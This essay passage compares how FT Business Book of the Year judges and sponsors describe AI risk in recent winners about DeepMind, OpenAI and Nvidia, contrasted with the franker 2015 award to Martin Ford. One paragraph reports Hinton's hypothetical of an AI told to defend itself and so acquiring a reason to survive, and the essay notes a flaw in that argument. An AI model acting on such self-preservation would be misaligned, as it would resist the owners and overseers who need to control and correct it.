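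Hassabis builds AI partly out of an almost religious curiosity. Mallaby told the podcaster Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, about a conversation in a London park in which Hassabis said that reality was "screaming" at him to understand it, and that understanding it would bring him closer to what he would call God. In the book, Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, describes the same motive more bluntly. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he did the research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

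Hassabis also expects someone to build AGI anyway and would rather it were him. Mallaby is fairly sympathetic. He told Mounk that AI company founders are an enlarged version of everyone else, since people have always accepted risks from technology and would still be living in caves if they hadn't. But Hassabis and his rivals are accepting a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, whereas someone who takes a new drug accepts the risk personally, usually after a regulator has checked the drug.

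It is also unclear whether the race was bound to happen. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the book as a history of DeepMind but disputes its tendency to present the race as inevitable. Much of Mallaby's own evidence is about personal quarrels and accidents. For example, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

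Mallaby became more worried as he worked on the book. He had assumed that machines would have no reason to attack anyone, because evolution hadn't given them a wish to survive. Hinton talked him out of this by describing someone who owns a powerful AI and fears that an enemy will attack it. The owner is too slow to respond, so they instruct the AI to defend itself, which gives it a reason to survive. The argument has a gap, since defending itself against hackers is not the same as resisting its owner, but it doesn't require the AI to be conscious. Mallaby thinks the chance of doom is not high but that putting it at zero is "crazy".

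### How Mallaby's DeepMind differs from Olson's

Mallaby and Olson agree on the main events but differ over why they happened. Olson writes that the talks with Facebook collapsed because Zuckerberg would not accept an ethics board. Mallaby writes that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both could be true, but Olson gives the ethics board more weight in the founders' decision.

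They also differ on who was to blame for the ethics board's failure. Olson stresses the suspicion that Google didn't want to give up a profitable technology. Mallaby puts more of the blame on Musk, who chaired the board's only meeting, and on Reid Hoffman. Both men listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. Mallaby has better evidence on DeepMind's later attempt to leave Google. He obtained leaked documents about three years of secret negotiations, known inside the company as Project Mario. He says the negotiations ended because Google could not accept outsiders having a say over its technology, which is very close to Olson's thesis.

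Olson concludes that governments should curb the power of large companies. Mallaby instead wants them to ban open-weight releases of the most powerful models, make laboratories spend perhaps 20% of the cost of large training runs on safety, and test models before release as the US Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. The ban would probably strengthen the companies that Olson worries about.

Mallaby spent thirty hours with Hassabis, which may have made him too kind to his subject. In The Wire, an Indian news site, Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain wrote that his admiration for Hassabis "sometimes tips into advocacy". They found the portrait of Altman less nuanced and thought Mallaby had made up his mind about Suleyman, who disputes the book's account of how he left DeepMind. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) complains that Mallaby never asks whether AGI is a deception or whether Hassabis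 really believes in it. This complaint looks weak, because few people now doubt that the technology is powerful, and a man who has pursued the same goal since at least 2010 probably believes in it.

The first complaint is more serious, and some of the evidence for it comes from Mallaby himself. He told Mounk that he won Hassabis over partly by arguing that the public would not accept AI unless its makers explained their motives. He also called Hassabis "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field". A biographer who offers to help the public accept a technology is not quite neutral. But Mallaby did include the story of the leaked documents, and he reports unflattering details, including Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could mislead his own staff.

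The reassurance has also become less relevant. By the end of the book, Hassabis has largely given up on formal safeguards and hopes instead to be present when people make the important decisions. He may still be present, but he no longer runs the laboratory, and someone else is now responsible for developing Google's main models. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in his new posts he will concentrate on AGI strategy and science, and spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

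### The Thinking Machine

Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine* is about Nvidia, which sells the equipment used for AI. The company started in 1993 and made chips for video games. To draw a moving picture, a computer has to do the same simple arithmetic for millions of dots at once, so Nvidia built chips that do many small calculations side by side. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then spent years making the chips usable for other work, mainly scientific research, although there were few customers and investors disliked the expense.

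Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students used a pair of Nvidia gaming cards to train a network that easily won an image-recognition contest. Huang recognised the importance of this result and, in 2014, told his staff by email that Nvidia was now an AI company. Witt said at the award dinner that Nvidia went on to take 90% of the market for chips that train AI. That share makes Huang unusually important to containment, because Nvidia is one of the choke points Suleyman identifies.

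Huang has little patience with questions about danger. At their last interview, Witt raised them and showed him an old film of the novelist Arthur C. Clarke predicting that machines would outthink people. Huang lost his temper. He said he had never read Clarke's books, and asked whether calculators had destroyed mathematics. The calculator comparison is a fair reply to some worries about jobs, but not to worries about losing control of AI, because a calculator doesn't pursue goals.

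Witt is more anxious than Huang. In *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an essay for *The New York Times* in October 2025, he concluded that a destructive AI had become a concrete possibility. His best-known remark, "I think robots are coming", is milder than it sounds. He was answering his own question about Nvidia's future, though Eastern Eye's *'Robots are coming'* calls the remark almost a warning. He then described robots that practise washing dishes in a simulation, so that they don't break real ones, and then download what they have learned. But he added that everything people take for granted would change.

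### Project Maven and Prophecy

The other two AI finalists of 2026 are about what institutions do with AI. In *Project Maven*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by sorting drone footage and now helps commanders find targets. The danger is that software speeds up killing until the people who approve each strike have no time to check it, and that armies then stop asking for their approval. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, argues in *Prophecy* that predictions are often a way of exercising power. If a bank refuses a loan because its software predicts a default, the applicant never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Forecasts about AI can work the same way, when executives who call superintelligence inevitable persuade investors and governments to act as though it were.

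## How the judges and the organiser describe AI risk

When the FT announces a winner, it publishes a short statement from its editor, who chairs the judges, and usually one from the sponsor. These statements are the closest thing the prize has to official reasons. In her statements as editor on the three recent AI winners, Roula Khalaf didn't mention any danger. The table sorts phrases from the editor's and sponsors' statements by what they praise, and includes the 2015 award to Martin Ford for comparison.

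| Winner | Reporting and writing | Founders | Importance | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of the Robots* (2015) | "deeply-researched" | None | "public policy debate" | Work must be "radically redesigned" |
| *Supremacy* (2024) | "deeply reported" | "most influential entrepreneurs" | "defining technology of our age" | None |
| *The Thinking Machine* (2025) | "rigorous research" | "single-minded entrepreneur" | "most consequential companies" | None |
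| *The Infinity Machine* (2026) | "wonderfully written and reported" | "most influential pioneers" | "critical era in global business" | None |

### The three recent winners

Khalaf's statement on *Supremacy*, which Modern Diplomacy reprinted, is the hardest to reconcile with the book. She praised Olson for presenting AI's development as a "thrilling race" for technical mastery, commercial success and future dominance. Olson also describes a race, and uses the word in her subtitle, but in her account it helped cause both laboratories to lose their safeguards, and the need to build a business was a large part of the reason. Peter Harrison of Schroders praised the book's deep insights but did not specify any. A year later Schroders attributed the award to Olson's account of the origins of AI and the rivalry between the founders.

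Lack of space doesn't fully explain the omission. Olson's publisher, Pan Macmillan, also wanted to sell an exciting story, and it included the warning in the first sentence or two of its advertising. It described the book as the story of two companies' struggles to use their technology for good, and of "the dangerous direction that they're now going in".

The statements on *The Thinking Machine* match the book more closely. Khalaf praised Witt for exploring what drives Jensen Huang, according to Shelf Awareness' *Awards* (2025), and most of the book is about how Huang built Nvidia. Richard Oldfield, Harrison's successor at Schroders, said it captured "the spirit and challenges of our time". The only challenges he mentioned were rapid change and increasing complexity, which he thought the whole shortlist helped people to navigate. Neither he nor Khalaf brought up the argument about the dangers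 of AI in which Huang lost his temper with Witt, but leaving this memorable scene out of a short tribute doesn't misrepresent the book.

*The Infinity Machine* falls somewhere in between. Khalaf accurately called it an exploration of Hassabis's life and work. Talking Biz News, probably borrowing from the FT's announcement, described Hassabis as "the visionary behind Google DeepMind", and Schroders had used the same word for Huang the year before. But Hassabis thinks the technology he is building could be disastrous, and he builds it anyway. Mallaby's publisher again put this more plainly. Penguin Australia's description of the book compared Hassabis's position with that of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atom bomb, and added that the technology "may ultimately control him" and the rest of humanity. Khalaf's phrase "critical era" could cover all this, but only readers who already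 know about it would see that.

### The 2015 award

The FT and its sponsor used to be franker about AI risk. In McKinsey's *Robots and risk at the Business Book of the Year awards* (2015), Dominic Barton, then head of McKinsey, said that companies and governments were racing into a world where both work and the workforce would need to be "radically redesigned". Lionel Barber, the FT's editor before Khalaf, said in the same piece that the judges had disagreed with some of Ford's conclusions but were unanimous about the verdict and the book's impact. The press release, which Adweek quoted, raised the possibility of "catastrophic levels of inequality and economic insecurity". The FT's news report began by calling the book "disturbing and often bleak", according to the copy in Kekenet's *2015年FT/麦肯锡最佳商业图书奖揭晓* (2015).

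Barton's warning was still milder than Ford's, since redesigning work is something managers do with help from consultancies like McKinsey. Ford said in his acceptance speech that more training and education might not be the solution. His proposal of a guaranteed income divided the judges. Business Insider's *Why 'Rise of the Robots' was named the most important business book* quotes the FT as reporting that nobody questioned the force of his argument, though some disliked his solutions.

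Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a judge of the award, was one of the doubters. He called basic income "a plan of near last resort" and didn't accept that it was inevitable. He attended the only meeting of DeepMind's ethics board and later backed OpenAI.

The reason for the change in tone is unclear. The editor changed, but the panel didn't change completely, since Mohamed El-Erian and Shriti Vadera were judges in both 2015 and 2024. The mood of the time may have played a part. In *The FT & McKinsey Business Book of the Year*, the bookseller Porchlight noted a sharp increase in 2015 in technology books that sounded an alarm. But fear of AI was still common in 2024.

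A better explanation is probably the kind of book that won. Ford's book is an argument, and it's difficult to praise an argument without mentioning its subject. Olson, Witt and Mallaby wrote about people, so Khalaf could praise the people. This explanation fits Witt and Mallaby better than Olson, who has a thesis and states it repeatedly.

### What Andrew Hill says about the books

Hill, who has no vote, talks about the finalists at much greater length than the judges do.

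Hill told Roell in 2023 that his overall impression of Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* was of a warning, and that people had to start work on guardrails to prevent "a disaster for humanity". He said Suleyman had set out to write a very optimistic book but had become more pessimistic along the way. Asked for the worst case, Hill mentioned AI systems producing solutions that turn out to be bad for people, a race to the bottom between AI-driven machines, somebody turning the tools into weapons against another state, and accidents caused by human error. He admitted that he hadn't come out of the book "whistling a happy tune", but thought it could help to prevent the worst.

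About five weeks before Khalaf praised the thrilling race, Hill told Roell that *Supremacy* also carried a "broader warning" about putting AI in the service of commercial interests. He said that big companies had "corralled" Altman and Hassabis, and that the lack of safeguards meant greater risks. This is a good summary of Olson's argument, and it was short enough to fit in a press release.

He was more relaxed about *Unit X*, the 2024 finalist on the Pentagon's dealings with Silicon Valley. As a former management editor, he was fascinated by how a huge bureaucracy could work with impatient start-ups. He said the book raised questions about the moral value of defence and the crossover between "money making and war making". But he discussed these as matters for governments and companies to settle between them, and didn't ask whether the weapons might become harder to control.

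When Hill described *The Thinking Machine* to Roell in 2025, he talked about Huang's drive, luck and skill at table tennis, and called the book one of his favourites of the year. He said nothing about the dangers of AI. The risks he saw were geopolitical, and he thought the world's future prosperity and peace depended on questions such as whether the United States would let Nvidia sell its best chips to Chinese customers and whether China would supply enough of the rare earths that chip factories need. So Hill tends to talk about the dangers of AI when they are a book's main subject, and otherwise he talks about business and politics, much as Khalaf does.

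The introduction to *The Best Business Books of 2026* (Roell, 2026) says that Hill will discuss the 2026 finalists, which range from "the perils of prophecy" to the realities of "the race for superintelligence". These phrases come from the interviewer's website rather than from Hill, but they mention peril and superintelligence, which Khalaf's statements that year did not.

The FT's podcasts follow a similar pattern. In the notes to *What was the best business book of 2023?* (2023), an episode of its management podcast Working It, the newspaper said that Suleyman's book discusses the "fearsome risks" that AI poses to humanity. It described Olson's interview on its business podcast, Behind the Money, as being about "the rise and risks of AI" and stressed the need for oversight. When Witt appeared on the same podcast in December 2025, the FT described the episode as being about "Nvidia's rise"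 and did not mention risks.

### A judge's toast to human intelligence

Daisuke Arakawa, a 2024 judge and an executive at Nikkei, the FT's owner, made the most worried public remark about AI of anyone on the recent panels. Eastern Eye reported that he told the 2025 award dinner that AI was transforming society "at an alarming rate". He added that people were saying it was only a matter of time before an artificial superintelligence surpassed the human mind.

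Arakawa didn't say what he was afraid of, and he attributed the forecast to others. He then said he believed in human potential and proposed a toast to the guests' health, their success and "human intelligence". It would be unfair to expect a theory of AI risk from an after-dinner speech, but his few sentences contained more about the subject than the official statements on the three winners did.

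Hill had noticed the same wish to stand up for people. He told Krippendorff in 2024 that as technology books began to dominate the entries, so did a parallel set of books with "human" in the title. He thinks the rise of machines also makes people appreciate where humans are important. That is comforting for managers, who want to know what their staff will still be needed for, but less comforting for anyone worried about machines that need no staff.

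### Does the prize play down the risk?

There seems to be little published argument over how the judges treat AI risk. Andrew Keen, who later interviewed Olson, publicly defended the 2015 award. In The Next Web's *Robots are going to take our jobs* (2015), he wrote that Ford deserved to win and hoped that people could now stop pretending there was no problem and start looking for solutions. He complained that Hoffman had rejected a guaranteed income without offering an alternative. Keen had a stake in the matter, since critics had called his own books on technology too gloomy. The awards since 2024 don't appear to have prompted a similar debate.

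In 2023, Khalaf said that the finalists covered some of the biggest issues of the time, from "the advance of artificial intelligence" to "the relentless pressure on natural resources" (Talking Biz News, 2023). Unlike the phrase about natural resources, the one about AI could describe good news, although the AI book on that list, Suleyman's, warns about the technology's risks. *FT announces shortlist for Business Book of the Year* (Roush, 2026) quotes her on "disruptive new technology", a description that many executives would take as praise.

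Khalaf does mention risk elsewhere. When Amy Edmondson's book on failure beat *The Coming Wave* in 2023, Khalaf praised it for showing how to "deal with risk" and said it had important lessons for managers everywhere, The Bookseller reported. Barton's remark about redesigning work also concerned something managers can act on. Few managers can do anything about superintelligence, or about Google's refusal to let outsiders supervise DeepMind. That may be why the statements omit these risks, though a handful of press releases is limited evidence.

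An editor may also talk about entrepreneurs and companies simply because the statements are two or three sentences of congratulation and the prize is for insight into business. The judges' choice of book also matters more than their description of it, because someone who buys *Supremacy* for the story of a thrilling race still gets all of Olson's warnings.

The shortlists don't suggest that the judges only want good news. The 2023 list included Siddharth Kara's *Cobalt Red*, about the terrible conditions in which Congolese miners dig up cobalt, which is used in batteries. Hill thought that Ed Conway's *Material World*, an admiring book about mining and raw materials, was probably the only finalist that didn't fit a "template of outright scepticism" about business. That seems an exaggeration, since Edmondson's book was on the same list, but his remark still suggests that the judges were open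 to criticism of business.

The FT's news pages also gave a fuller account of *Supremacy* than its editor did. Komersant Ukrainian's *The Financial Times has chosen the best business book of the year* (2024) summarises the newspaper's report on the award, including how backers like Microsoft and Google pushed the two start-ups towards commercial products. So the omission looks more like a habit of award announcements than a newspaper policy. It is still a fault here, because the editor's statement leaves out the book's main point and makes the race sound like fun.

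The judges deliberate in private, and only a few of their remarks have become public. In 2015 one of them called Ford's book "hard-headed and all-encompassing". In 2024 Hill mentioned that at least one judge wished they had had *Tribal*, Michael Morris's book on group instincts, when running a company or a team. Business leaders might well read *Supremacy* for similar lessons about running a company, but no judge's private view of Olson's warnings has become public.
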